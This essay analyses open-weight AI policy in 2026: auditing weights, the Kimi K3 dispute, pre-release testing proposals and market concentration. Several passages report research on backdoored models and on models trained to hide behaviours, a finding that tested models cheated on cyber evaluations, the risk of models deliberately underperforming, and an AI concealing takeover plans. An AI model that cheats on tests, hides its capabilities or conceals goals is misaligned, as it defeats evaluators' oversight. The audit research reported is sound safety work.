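Suppose a chatbot gives biased answers about one political party. Anyone can notice this by asking it questions, and people with the weights can ask as many as they like without the developer's permission. But there is no faulty line of code to find, because billions of weights contribute to each answer, and the same weights also help the model answer questions about cooking. Fine-tuning on fairer answers may fix the replies that people test, but nobody can read the new weights to confirm that the bias won't return when someone asks in a different way.

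Researchers can read a few things directly from weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a secret phrase appears in the prompt. Khilar identified part of the phrase in all 14 ordinary cases by analysing the weights without running the model. But the models had only about one eight-thousandth as many weights as K3. The method's overall ranking also failed when the attacker had trained the model to avoid detection, although traces of the phrase remained.

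Larger models and subtler behaviours are harder to audit. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of a model and gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or flattering the user. Most of the results come from Llama 3.3 70B.

They then trained each version not to admit what it was doing. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned every version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

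With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which wrote many varied openings for the model to continue and didn't look inside it, raised this to 58%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal calculations did worse than the best prompting tools. One of these, meant to make the model more honest, reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the model reported faults it didn't have. On the versions hardest to investigate, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

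One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, and to treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through conversation, and none of the tools for looking inside the model helped. When the investigator could make the model write the user's side of a conversation, it succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts on two of the versions, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

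This trick requires control over the exact text that goes into the model. Anyone who runs the weights always has that control, which customers of a closed service often lack. Access to weights can therefore help people find a hidden behaviour even when they learn nothing from examining the model's internals.

Future investigators may do better than these results suggest, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and a stronger one might use the tools more effectively. But real cases may be harder, because the researchers planted each behaviour with a short period of fine-tuning, which can leave clearer traces than gradual development during training.

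Many people examining a model's weights can find more of its faults than its developer would alone, but they can't give the assurance that comes from reading a repaired line of code. Publishing the data brings the process closer to that of open-source software. With ZebraLogic, outsiders found the copied questions, identified the dataset that contained them and told a developer who could correct it. But a volunteer who repairs a training dataset has to wait for someone to pay for the next training run, whereas a repaired open-source program can usually be rebuilt on a laptop.

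### Using a model and building its successor

Scott Alexander is glad that weights reveal so little about how to build a model. In a footnote to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he recalls that he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open. They had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who obtained them "could be their own frontier lab". He finds that scarier than the present situation, in which people with a model's open weights can "use it but not improve upon it".

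"Not improve" is an exaggeration, because fine-tuning can make a model better at a particular job. But Alexander is right about building a successor.

Publishing the data, code and methods would teach people much more of this. Landay points out that nearly every major advance in modern AI design, including the mixture-of-experts approach that K3 uses, came from published research. If a developer stopped releasing weights, as Alibaba did with its best Qwen models, a university or smaller country with the data, code and methods could continue the work, provided it could get the chips. Power would then spread both to people who use somebody else's model and to people who can decide what a new one learns.

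The same recipe would help people build dangerous models. A better training method reduces the cost of every model trained afterwards, including models more capable than any yet released, while released weights save outsiders the cost of training just one. If a published method cut the computing needed for a $100 million model by 90%, many more groups could afford the remaining $10 million. They wouldn't need to remove another developer's safeguards, because they could build the model without any. They could also use a filter designed to remove dangerous documents to collect them for training instead.

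A published method can't be recalled either, and it may stay useful longer than a model because it becomes cheaper to use as chips improve.

The risk of publishing training methods depends on whose methods they are. The recipes for Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon produce models well behind the best closed ones, so they give little help to anyone trying to build something more dangerous than what is already available. The leading developers' methods could help much more. But secrecy also hinders safety work. O'Brien and colleagues published a training method for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, so other developers can now copy it.

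Developers could meet some of the critics' demands without publishing their methods. Someone checking for copyrighted books or test answers needs to search the training data, but doesn't need to know how to train a model cheaply. A developer could let regulators and researchers run searches on its own computers while keeping its training code private. That would not satisfy the developer who wants to remove Reddit from the training data and retrain the model, or Landay, who wants universities to build leading systems themselves. A release that let universities do that would also let any other group with the same money and chips do it.

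## The case for testing before release

Some people propose that experts test each powerful model before release, and that the results, rather than a general rule for or against publishing weights, decide whether the developer may publish it. Developers could publish a model that translates menus but not one that could guide a novice through making a virus. The idea gained support in July 2026, when a strong Chinese model led US officials to consider restrictions and more than 200 companies eventually signed a letter against them.

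### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July, began selling access to it and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The model came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the US government wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese models like it. Officials had considered several plans the year before, including one that would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation had blocked these plans, but some of those colleagues had since left.

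The officials were targeting Chinese models, not open weights in general. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration backed open models while accusing Moonshot of copying Claude Fable, which Moonshot denies. But in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said there is "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. A ban on Chinese models would therefore have denied American companies many of the strongest open models.

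Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Palantir and Hugging Face, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on Friday 24 July. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* pointed out. Amazon and SpaceX signed later, and by 2 August Willison counted 235 signatories. Anthropic did not sign, and Dario Amodei published the company's reply on 27 July, the day Moonshot posted K3's weights.

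The administration backed away from a ban after the industry protested, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting. In November it was considering a milder step, requiring US companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

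### What the letter's signatories argue

The signatories of the Nvidia letter argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They expect this to create competition among cloud companies, chipmakers and application developers as well as model developers. They also want customers to be able to avoid depending on a single supplier, keep their data to themselves and adapt a model to their needs.

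Some supporters of open weights argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that many teams examining a model will find more of its flaws. They add that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They admit that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, but don't think this justifies a ban. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

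The signatories support testing. They list evaluation and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) among the things open weights make possible. But they don't make testing a condition of release or explain what should happen if a test finds something dangerous in weights people have already downloaded.

### Amodei's reply

In the statement Anthropic published, Amodei agreed with much of the letter. He accepted that open weights widen access to AI, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He also agreed that governments should use targeted measures to deal with improper distillation.

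He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and gave the example of biological weapons, where a defence would take years even in the best case.

The word "necessarily" exaggerates the disagreement. The signatories wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. They did state flatly that open models broaden defensive capability, but they never claimed that defenders would gain more than attackers.

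Amodei also opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models. He thought a ban would do nothing to stop people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It also wouldn't help with his greater fear, that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. Such a government might never let outsiders see its most dangerous model.

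Instead he made three proposals: stop selling powerful chips to China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The first two are mainly meant to slow China down, and only the tests would determine which weights a developer may publish.

Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Scott Alexander found this ambiguous, writing in Astral Codex Ten that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that happens, a test that applies equally to open and closed models could still amount to a ban on the strongest open ones. Amodei argues that nobody should assume this result in advance. He wants tests to establish whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk, and he mentions new training methods that might help.

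### Why a mistaken pass costs more for open weights

A developer can correct a closed model after release, so a mistake in testing it does less lasting damage. Suppose a test has a 1 in 20 chance of passing a dangerous model, which criminals would then use to cause $10 million of damage a month. If the model is closed, its developer notices and blocks the misuse after one month. If the weights are public, the misuse continues for 24 months, until people have improved their defences. The expected damage from mistaken passes is:

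closed: 0.05 × 1 × $10 million = $0.5 million

open: 0.05 × 24 × $10 million = $12 million

The test for open weights would have to miss only 1 dangerous model in 480 to bring the second figure down to the first. The numbers are invented, but they show that the longer a mistake lasts, the more reliable the test has to be.

The calculation overstates the advantage of closed models because it assumes that developers notice misuse quickly. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took days or weeks to learn that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems. The calculation also assumes that harm builds up gradually, as it does with fraud. If someone used a model to start a pandemic in the model's first month, switching it off would not stop the virus. Public weights would still give attackers many more months to try.

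A test can also fail a model that is safe. The public then loses some months of benefit, but the developer can publish the weights after a better test. A mistaken pass can't be put right, so it makes sense to hold the weights back when the results are unclear. In the meantime the developer can sell access to the model, which lets outsiders test it.

Moonshot hosted K3 for 11 days before releasing its weights. On 23 July, four days before the release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found K3 well behind the best closed models at hacking. But they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and K3's overall score came from a single set of 41 tasks. AISI said it planned to test K3 in the same way as other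 open models once Moonshot released the weights, but by then a bad result could not have stopped the release.

### What a release test would have to cover

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a detailed proposal, its Advanced AI Framework, which would require developers to test for four dangers: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar list in July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His list also includes signs of deception and attempts by a model to get around its safeguards.

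Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* goes further, proposing tests of how easily attackers can hijack a model with hidden instructions and whether it repeats the Chinese Communist Party's views. Repeating propaganda is a fault, but giving a government the power to judge a model's politics is very different from asking it to prevent epidemics. China already screens models for political content before it lets companies offer them to the public.

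Testers would also have to treat open and closed models differently. Under its framework, Anthropic assesses whether a model poses a significant risk as deployed, with its safeguards active. People who download weights can remove the safeguards, so testers should measure what an open model can do without them. They would need to fine-tune it to stop refusing, teach it some of the specialist knowledge it lacks and connect it to the tools an attacker would use. A closed model could then pass because of its safeguards while an equally capable open model failed.

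This is hard to reconcile with another part of Anthropic's framework, under which the government would hold equally capable models to the same standards. A developer whose open model failed could complain that an equally capable closed model had passed.

The rules also need to define which models to test. Anthropic would cover models whose training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The largest Olmo 3 model took about 2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of that, assuming Ai2's chips ran at 40% of their top speed. K3 would pass the limit after training on about 16 trillion tokens, by the rule of six operations per weight per token and counting only the 104 billion weights it uses for each token. The K2 Team used nearly as many tokens to pre-train a smaller model.

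But Anthropic's framework would also cover only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company that earned $400 million and spent $900 million would be exempt, however dangerous its model. These thresholds could exempt some developers who give their weights away, since they may earn less than companies that sell access. Hassabis avoids this problem by covering any model that scores highly enough on a regularly updated set of benchmarks, whoever made it. Amodei's July statement also refers to all sufficiently capable models, without mentioning revenue.

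### Who would run the tests, and what would follow a failure

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI models to aircraft, which need the approval of the Federal Aviation Administration. Either a government agency or private testers that the government authorises and inspects could test the models. If developers choose their own testers, they may pick the most lenient. In its framework, Anthropic suggests that the government rate testers and assign the best ones at random, and that a common industry fund pay them.

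Hassabis prefers an industry-funded body under government supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before being offered in the United States.

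CAISI, a government body, already does some of this work. The Just Security article that proposes tests for propaganda estimates that CAISI could evaluate models regularly for $60 million a year. Its author, a former State Department official, saw CAISI test a DeepSeek model within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held back the results for months. A testing body would therefore need both funding and a deadline for publishing its findings.

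The US government's scheme, which officials presented to companies on 4 August, is voluntary and covers only closed models (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). It leaves out the models whose release nobody can undo, which is the reverse of what the argument from irreversibility supports. Officials said they were considering adding open-weight models (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

If a model failed testing, Anthropic's framework would let the government fine the developer, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict the use of a model already in service. The government could not restrict weights that people had already downloaded, so it would have to act before release for open models. If it blocked an open release, the developer could still sell access with safeguards, retrain the model without the dangerous material, or wait until defenders had fixed the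 flaws the model could exploit and then try again.

In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that was more cautious about government power. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). Imminence is hard to show for open weights, because an attacker may spend months fine-tuning a model before using it. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. After similar criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026).

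### Whether testing would favour large companies

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex approval process. Startups and open-source developers would find it much harder, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed when comparing the three companies' proposals. Secrecy makes this worse. The White House decided not to publish its August framework, so most companies couldn't find out which models it covered or who would get early access to them, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

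Supporters of testing reply that their rules would exempt small developers. The exemption would protect a university training something like Olmo, but not a young company trying to match the leading models and give the weights away. Such a company is the most useful competitor to the big developers, and it would face the same tests with far fewer staff. Public funding for the tests, published standards and a fixed deadline would help. The delay would also cost the company less if it sold access during the review, as Moonshot did before releasing K3's weights.

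### What testers can miss

A model may pass its tests and become dangerous after someone fine-tunes it. Testers can try fine-tuning it themselves, but they have a few weeks and a limited budget, while attackers have as long as they like and can use tools and training methods developed after the tests. A test therefore measures what testers could get from a model in the time they had, which may be less than others will get from it later.

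Testers could leave a safety margin by failing any open model that comes close to a dangerous level of ability. A wide margin would block some harmless models, though, and nobody knows how wide it should be. Developers could also make models harder to misuse, for example by filtering the training data as O'Brien and colleagues did.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that every model the UK institute has tested has tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, which is a safer mistake than underestimating a model that deliberately did badly. Hassabis wants the testing body to write its own secret questions so that developers can't train models to do well on them, but this would not stop a model from hiding what it can do.

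### Developers who refuse to be tested

The White House's voluntary framework gives Chinese companies little reason to take part. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios.

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes letting any company sell its models in the United States if they pass the same tests as American ones. It argues that China could hardly object, since China also requires foreign developers to submit their models for approval. Moonshot would have something to lose by refusing, because its licence for K3 lets it negotiate terms with large hosting providers.

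This gives a developer a reason to cooperate but doesn't stop one that refuses. If Moonshot gave up its American customers and published the weights anyway, criminals could still download them. Amodei himself objects to a ban on the grounds that excluding a model from legitimate American businesses does little to keep it from attackers, and the same objection applies here.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons made with AI. But he also wants the United States to deny China chips, so Chinese leaders might reasonably suspect that the tests are another way to hold their companies back.

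### Who profits from each position

Nearly everyone in the dispute has money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if many organisations run their own models. Replit, which builds on other companies' models, told Forlini that Chinese models could push prices down. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with free ones. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) adds that academics support open models partly because their research, including Artzi's own at Cornell, depends on them.

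OpenAI's position is the hardest to explain by its products alone. Shortly before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI then signed the letter. Forlini suggests that OpenAI, which had worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, may have been worried about the government deciding which models companies can offer.

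These interests are a reason to check each side's claims and to have models tested by people whom the developers neither choose nor pay directly. They don't show which claims are false. Anthropic's October draft helps in judging the company's sincerity, since the rules would bind Anthropic too. Hashim thought the company's business interests had won.

### Waiting until harm appears

Alexander expects open weights to eventually become too dangerous to allow, but he wouldn't put effort into restricting them now. He argues that the public resents paying to prevent a disaster, then reacts strongly, even excessively, once one begins. He concludes that campaigners should push for early action only when acting at the first sign of trouble would be too late. He thinks this is true of a takeover by a superintelligent AI, because the AI would hide its plans until it was ready to act.

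He doesn't think it is true of criminals using open-weight models. If they cause billions of dollars of damage by hacking, he expects governments to ban such models long before the internet collapses. He makes a similar argument about biological attacks. The median attack by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them 1,000 times as effective, so he expects the first sign to be something like an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one, after which the government would panic and ban everything.

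Alexander admits a weakness in this. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempt between the twofold and the thousandfold stage. Suppose attempts happen at random, once every two years on average, and AI takes one year to get from the first stage to the second. The chance of no attempt in that year is:

e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, or 61%

Alexander thinks it more likely that AI will also make attacks more frequent. With two attempts a year, the chance of no warning falls to e^(−2), or about 14%. Investigators would also have to discover that the attacker had used AI. He also answers that hacking alone will probably alarm governments enough to act.

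A ban after the first attack would stop further releases, but the models already published would stay in circulation. Waiting is therefore safe only if none of those models can help with a much worse attack than the first. Tests would be one way to find out, and Alexander doesn't oppose them. He says people should still support policies that are good for other reasons, even if they happen to restrict open weights.

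## Whether open weights spread control or only use

Supporters of open weights, including Ng, expect them to stop a few companies from controlling AI. Many people use open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, they handled 78% of tokens in the last full week of November, up from 31% a year earlier, according to the company's *State of AI 2026* (2026). But the people using these models didn't decide what the models learned, and most couldn't train a replacement.

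### Where control can sit

An AI service needs chips, training, the resulting weights, a hosting provider to run them and an application that people use. A few companies can dominate any one of these layers, and releasing the weights affects each layer differently.

It changes the weights layer most. Before the release, the developer decides who may have a copy. Afterwards nobody can.

Open weights also change hosting a great deal. A closed model can have several hosts. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) notes that Amazon and Google both sell Anthropic's models. But Anthropic sets the terms for all its hosts, and in June 2026 it switched Fable 5 off for everyone. The hosts of an open-weight model can keep serving it without its developer, and Demirer and colleagues found that some of these models had more than 20 hosts in 2025. A small enough model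 needs no host. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, with no signal.

Open weights let companies that make applications choose which model their products run on. Cursor, an American company that sells a programming assistant, built on a Chinese open-weight model and used the hosting company Fireworks to run it during further training, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. This made Cursor less dependent on Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell competing assistants. Programmers who use Cursor didn't gain the same independence, because Cursor still decides which model they get and what it costs.

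Open weights change training much less, since the developer keeps the data, most of the methods and the computing power. People can fine-tune the weights, but few do. 观察者网 reports survey results from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, in which 10% of AI developers did further training on a model in 2026 and 91% of those used an outside partner, so fewer than 1 in 100 did it on their own.

Releasing a model's weights does not help anyone manufacture chips. It may strengthen existing chipmakers, because every organisation that runs its own copy needs hardware.

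### Counting the same market in two ways

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among a hundred companies scores 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

Suppose three closed providers account for 40%, 35% and 25% of all AI use:

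40² + 35² + 25² = 3,450

Another developer then releases an open-weight model that takes 30% of use, and ten hosting providers each sell a tenth of that. If the closed providers keep their proportions, they now have 28%, 24.5% and 17.5%. Counting by host, the score is:

28² + 24.5² + 17.5² + (10 × 3²) ≈ 1,781

Counting by model developer, one company accounts for the whole 30%:

28² + 24.5² + 17.5² + 30² ≈ 2,591

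Dividing 10,000 by a score gives the number of equal-sized companies in a market that would have that score. The market had the equivalent of 2.9 companies before the release. It now has the equivalent of 5.6 hosts but only 3.9 developers.

The gap of 810 points exists because ten competing hosts all sell one developer's model. The score by host is relevant to a customer worried about a price rise or a closed account, since nine other companies offer the same model. If a customer needs the next model to be better at Swahili, the score by developer is more relevant, because none of the ten hosts can do anything about that.

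The gap between the two scores grows if the open model does well. With 60% of use, it would lower the score by host to 912 but raise the score by developer to 4,152, which is higher than before the release. The developer score passes its pre-release level once the open model has a little more than half the market. A very successful release can therefore make hosting competitive while leaving more of the world dependent on one company's choices about training.

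Both scores are simplified. The score by host assumes equal hosts, but real hosts are far from equal. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) found traffic at only 82 of OpenRouter's 103 providers in late August, and estimated that OpenAI alone was billing $3.26 million a day there. The score by developer overstates the power of open developers, because it gives a developer with 30% of use the same weight whether its model is open or closed. The developer of an open model can't switch off other hosts' copies or set their prices, so it has less power than a closed developer of the same size.

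### How much people use open-weight models

Several companies pass requests from customers to models and publish what they see. Besides OpenRouter, they include Vercel, which runs websites and applications for other companies, and Databricks, which manages business data. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* covers July 2026. Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) gives usage shares for Databricks from July to November. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) relies largely on a survey. According to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026), the polling company Morning Consult questioned about 400 decision-makers at US businesses for it.

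| Source | Whose use it covers | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Developers buying through a marketplace, November 2026 | 78% | Just over a quarter |
| Vercel | Applications using its gateway, July 2026 | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| Blake | Businesses using Databricks, November 2026 | 30.9% | No figure |
| Menlo Ventures | US businesses, September 2026 | 19% | 4% |

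The shares differ so much mainly because the gateways have different customers. People come to OpenRouter to switch easily between models, so they are the most likely to try a cheap new one. The Databricks figures come from more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026), but cover only the models that Databricks hosts. The figures from all three gateways also leave out models that people run on their own computers.

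The open-weight share has been rising. On Vercel, it rose from 11% in April to 56% in August, Kitson (2026) reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. On Databricks, it was 7.3% in July. Even among the businesses in Menlo's report, it rose from 11% to 19% in a year.

Token counts are a poor measure of how many people or businesses rely on a model, though. AI agents work through long tasks by calling a model repeatedly, and they reread their files and earlier work at every step. OpenRouter found that the average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a request from a person. In November agents accounted for 79% of tokens but only 21% of requests. One company that moves its overnight coding agents to a cheap model can therefore use more tokens than thousands of people asking questions.

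The market became much more concentrated by revenue during a year in which open-weight models nearly doubled their share of use. Menlo Ventures, which is an investor in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic's share of what businesses spend on access to models through software rose from 40% in 2025 to 55% in 2026. OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. The sum of the squares of these three shares, a standard measure of concentration, rose from about 2,770 to 4,067. Smaller companies could add at most 144 points to the first figure and 25 to the second.

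Revenue matters for control because it pays for the next training run. An open-weight developer whose model does 20% of the work but earns 4% of the revenue will struggle to keep up with the companies that collect the rest, unless it has other funding.

### Prices and the $25 billion estimate

The two shares in Menlo's report are consistent with the prices it gives. According to 岳, a million tokens cost businesses about $0.13 on average from an open model and $0.70 from a closed one. If open models supply 19% of tokens at those prices, they should receive 4.2% of the money, close to the 4% reported.

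Those averages compare models of different quality. Using data from OpenRouter's website, Demirer and colleagues compared models with similar benchmark scores and found that the open ones were about 90% cheaper in 2025. The discount is smaller among the most capable models. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a widely used index of AI ability and cost 60% as much.

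A popular estimate is that people could save about $25 billion a year by using open models more. It comes from a working paper by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, "The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy", which Nagle (2025) introduced to a wider audience in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*. The working paper also uses OpenRouter data. According to MIT Sloan's summary, open models had only 20% of the tokens, although they reached about 90% of closed models' performance on release and cost 87% less to run. Moving customers to the best choice would cut average spending by more than 70%. Nagle and Yue then extended that saving from OpenRouter to the whole market.

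The estimate assumes that if a cheaper open model scores as well as a closed one, customers gain nothing by paying for the closed one. Sometimes that's true, and they just haven't looked at the alternatives. But benchmarks miss some things that businesses pay for. Mozilla cites a test of finding several facts in a very long document, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. Closed providers also tend to include the security and privacy certifications that a hospital or bank needs. Some of the $25 billion probably pays for these advantages.

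Newer data show customers on OpenRouter doing much of what Nagle and Yue recommended. The average price of a million paid tokens there fell from $0.88 in early January 2026 to $0.14 in late November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). OpenRouter attributes 28% of that fall to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models and 33% to the reuse of text that a model has already processed, for which providers charge less. Open weights saved these customers a lot of money, but saving money doesn't give them any say over how developers train models.

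### How few companies train the popular models

凤凰网 reports that seven of the ten most-used open-weight developers on OpenRouter are Chinese, and that those seven account for 83% of open-weight tokens there. A single model can also dominate usage. In the week to 7 December 2026, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* put one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 77.8 trillion tokens and the runner-up, another version of the same model, at 13 trillion.

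American businesses have favoured a different Chinese developer. 岳 reports that 61% of their spending on open models goes to Moonshot's Kimi, 15% to DeepSeek, 11% to Zhipu's GLM, 7% to Meta's Llama and 3% to Alibaba's Qwen. The squares of these shares add up to 4,125. By this measure, open models are as concentrated among developers as the whole market is.

Chinese models receive 89% of US business spending on open models, as headlines about this survey said. But open models receive only 4% of all US business spending on models, so the Chinese share of the total is about 3.6%. The Chinese models' share of the work is certainly higher, since they are cheap.

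Chinese developers also have less power over these customers than their market share suggests. An American company can buy Kimi K3 from an American host, and the Chinese government couldn't order that host to turn it off. Moonshot keeps some influence through its licence terms for large hosts. It also decides what the next Kimi will be like and whether to publish it, and American customers have little say in either decision.

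There are many more small developers. Demirer and colleagues counted 43 organisations with models on OpenRouter at the start of 2025 and 85 by December, and most of the newcomers specialised in open models. Some of them had modified another developer's model instead of training their own. The Swiss consortium that Mozilla describes trained its own model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and code. More organisations can train models than the sales figures suggest, but few of them make models that many people use.

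### The argument that openness serves large companies

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West have made the best-known case that open AI doesn't change who holds power. Whittaker is president of the foundation behind the Signal messaging app, and West works at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. The three argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that companies use the word "open" loosely, often as marketing, and mix up ideas from open-source software and open science. They developed the argument in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, which Nature published in 2024.

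The Nature paper examines the models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power needed to build an AI system. The three authors accept that openness can bring real benefits by letting outsiders inspect, reuse and build on a system. But a person with a free model still needs chips and cloud services to run it at scale, and a few companies supply most of those. To build a rival model, they'd also need huge amounts of data and people to label and correct it. The authors conclude that openness alone doesn't reduce the concentration of power in AI.

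They also argue that openness can add to that concentration. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, which are free tools for building neural networks. Outside programmers who use them find bugs and write improvements at no cost to the company. They also get used to the company's way of working, so it can easily hire them and build what they make into its products. A free model can also bring in customers. If a cloud company gives away a model and charges $3 an hour to run it on its machines, it earns nothing from the model itself but collects $3 for each hour a customer runs it there.

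Widder and colleagues also wrote about how large companies were telling governments that open AI was good for innovation and democracy, or that it was dangerous, depending on what they sold. They worried that both claims distracted lawmakers from how concentrated the industry was. The industry letter of July 2026 fits this well, since a chip seller and a cloud company were among those praising open weights as a source of competition.

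Their argument is strongest for chips and training. The three largest American cloud companies all host models, and the makers of the strongest models have taken a growing share of the money. The argument is weaker for hosting, where OpenRouter counted 78 providers at the start of its 2026 study and 131 at the end. Many of these providers rent their machines from larger companies, so fewer than 131 are independent. Customers still have far more choice than a closed model gives them.

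The paper also predates most of the evidence. When it appeared, the best-known open-weight models came from Meta, and it was natural to treat openness as a strategy of large American companies. Most of the popular open-weight models now come from Chinese companies without a large share of the Western cloud market. Their releases have put pressure on the prices of the companies the authors were worried about, but this competition comes from a few new powerful developers.

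### The power to leave

Supporters of open weights can accept almost everything in the Nature paper and still reply that customers who can switch to an alternative have some power over model developers, even if they don't train models themselves.

Suppose a law firm uses a closed model to review contracts. An open model would cost it $3 per contract. The closed model does better work, which the firm values at an extra $4, and switching would cost $1 per contract once the firm has spread out the expense of changing its software. The closed provider can then charge up to:

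$3 + $4 + $1 = $8

If the provider charges more, the firm does better by leaving. Suppose a new open model cuts the value of the provider's quality advantage from $4 to $2. The most the provider can charge then falls to $6, even if the firm never switches. Only one developer has to train such a model to lower this limit, provided that several hosts compete to run it or the firm can run it itself.

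The same reasoning applies to other terms, since a provider that wants to read customers' documents or forbid certain research risks losing the customers who object. After the Fable order, Ng wanted people to have a model that no company or government could take away.

Some evidence suggests that customers do switch models. The leading model on OpenRouter in 2025 usually kept its place for only a few months, according to Demirer and colleagues, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of software developers, half used both open and closed models, which makes it easier for them to stop using one.

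But most moves have been from one closed model to another. Menlo estimates that Google lost more than half its share of business spending, while open models' share also fell, from 6% to 4%. The businesses that left Google mostly went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's losses limit its power, but open weights did little to cause them.

Many firms also make little use of their options. Demirer and colleagues found in data from Microsoft's cloud that about half of firms used more than one model by mid-2025, up from a quarter two years earlier, but most of those firms still sent over 90% of their requests to a single model. Databricks publishes a newer measure of how many businesses use several providers, and Le Monde Informatique reports that companies are diversifying. But this measure would tend to rise even if nobody's habits changed, because it counts every provider a company has used since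 20 July 2026. A company that tried a second provider once in August still counts as using two in November.

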